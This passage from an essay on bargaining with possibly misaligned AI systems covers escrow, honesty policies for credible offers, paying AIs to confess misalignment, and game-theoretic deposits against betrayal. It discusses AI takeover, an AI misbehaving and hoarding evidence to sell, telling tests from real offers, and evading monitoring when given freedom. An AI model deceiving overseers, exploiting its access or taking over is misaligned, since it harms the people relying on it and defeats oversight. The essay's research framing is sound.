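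Finnveden sees a different limit on formal promises. An AI that would be content with a millionth of the universe's resources may expect that, if it helps people, some of them will be grateful enough to give it that much even without a promise. A promise would then do little to change its behaviour.

### Why a deal that helps both sides can still fail

Suppose an AI would accept a guaranteed payment of 30 for help that is worth 100 to people. If it thinks they are 50 percent likely to pay, it will accept no less than 60. If people have to pay in advance and think the AI is 50 percent likely to deliver, they will offer no more than 50. Both would gain from a deal at 40 that each side kept, but their distrust leaves no price that both would accept.

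Judging the AI's work before paying removes one of these discounts, which is the main attraction of delayed judgment. People pay only for help they have received, so they can offer up to 100, and any price between 60 and 100 suits both sides. Delayed judgment doesn't help an AI that cares only about the near future. It also can't compensate people for a takeover, because by then they would have nothing left to withhold.

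Some kinds of help are easy to check immediately. If an AI reveals an innocent-looking prompt that makes other copies of itself misbehave, people can try the prompt. Good safety research is harder to check, and a promise not to take over is harder still. People are therefore best placed to buy evidence of misalignment. But in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the legal scholar Peter Salib points out that confessing may be a bad deal for the AI, because its developer may then modify it or refuse to deploy it. Paying for confessions could also encourage an AI to misbehave and save the evidence to sell later.

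There may be little time to make a deal. If capabilities advance quickly, an AI could go within one model generation from being too weak for humans to need a deal to being too strong to accept any offer they could reasonably make. A deal also requires the AI to want roughly the same thing in different conversations. Otherwise one copy may accept an offer that the others ignore.

The AI's greatest difficulty is telling whether the offer is real. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people routinely lie to AIs in tests, and that developers control much of what their AIs see and believe. So an AI offered money for a confession has good reason to suspect another test.

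Finnveden proposes three remedies in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. First, a company would never deceive its AIs about deals or run tests that closely imitate those deals. Second, it would choose a string of text, always tell the truth when that string is present, and block ordinary users from sending it. Third, it would compensate an AI that ended up worse off for helping people, especially if someone had deceived it.

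These policies conflict with the imperfect-recall tests described earlier, which work only because the AI can't tell a test from the real task. A developer can do both by reserving the string for genuine offers, since it can still deceive the AI when the string is absent. But the developer can then no longer test how the AI would respond to a false offer carrying the string. The AI also has to believe that the company keeps to the policy. Finnveden hopes that widespread public discussion of such a commitment, which later models would read in training, would be hard to fake.

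An AI with more freedom would be harder to deceive, a point Nardo (2025) discusses in replies to readers of *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*. A company could easily fake the few messages that reach a closely confined AI, but not everything an AI sees when it can move freely around the internet. But an AI with that freedom is also harder to monitor. People may therefore have to give an AI more opportunity to betray them before it can believe their promise to reward it for not doing so.

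### Would people pay once they were safe?

Once the AI has helped and people are safe, those people are in the position of Parfit's stranded motorist after he gets home and has yet to pay the driver who rescued him. The AI can't take its help back, and it may no longer be running. A company that reasons causally and expects to make no further deals would keep the money it promised the AI.

Escrow solves this for sums the company can hand over in advance, because the company then no longer holds the money. A government could still seize the fund, or trustees could betray the AI, so Stastny and colleagues want trustees who care about the foundation's purpose and are also bound by law. Nardo now thinks most of the credibility will come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, rather than from legal or cryptographic mechanisms. The legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would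 give AIs some protection that doesn't depend on such people.

A company that promises an AI a share of the universe is committing resources that it doesn't own and that nobody can put in escrow, on behalf of governments and future generations that haven't agreed. This makes an AI with modest wants much easier to bargain with than one that wants as much as possible, because the more ambitious AI needs a larger offer and has better reason to doubt it.

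Stephen Fowler, replying to Nardo, objected that such promises would give a manipulative AI another way to influence society, and that individual researchers might start negotiating on their own. Delaying large payments until people are secure would reduce the first danger, and addressing the second would require rules about who may make an offer.

There is little evidence so far about how AIs respond to real offers. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, instead of deceiving the experimenters. In one version, an objection could also earn up to $4,000 for causes of the model's choice. Claude accepted the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objection to Fish, who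 works on model welfare. The payment is a small start to a record that later AIs can read. Keeping a $4,000 promise costs a company almost nothing, so that record will be subject to the same doubt as an AI's own good conduct.

### Swapping the payoffs

An agreement can also change the payoff from betrayal. Brams and Kilgour (2021), in *A Note on Stabilizing Cooperation in the Centipede Game*, propose that whoever takes should receive the other player's share instead of their own. In the running example, the taker would then get the smaller share at every move.

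| Move | Who chooses | Taking brings | Taking brings after the swap | If everyone passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | 4 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | AI | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | Human | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | AI | 32 | 8 | 16 |

At move 4 the AI now gets 8 by taking and 16 by passing, so it passes. The human therefore passes at move 3, the AI at move 2 and the human at move 1. Backward induction undermined trust in the original game but now supports it, even though both players know which stage is last.

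In Brams and Kilgour's version, the swap happens if either player requests it at the start. An opportunistic AI that expects the human to trust it until the end would rather keep the original game and collect 32, but the human can insist on the swap. Brams and Kilgour examined the 16 centipede games that Iriberri and colleagues had designed. They found that the swap worked in every game where the total payoff kept growing but failed where it stayed the same or shrank, because continuing then creates no surplus to share.

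A deposit could have much the same effect as exchanging payoffs, which a human and an AI can't literally do. Suppose the AI has earned money that it values at 20, and a third party will give this money to the human if the AI exploits its access. Betrayal at move 4 then brings the AI 12 instead of 32, so it does better to pass. Any deposit worth more than 16 to the AI is enough.

The third party must still be able to enforce the arrangement after the betrayal. A bank could do so if an AI agent stole from one company, but an AI that had taken control of the banks and courts could keep the 32 and take back its deposit.
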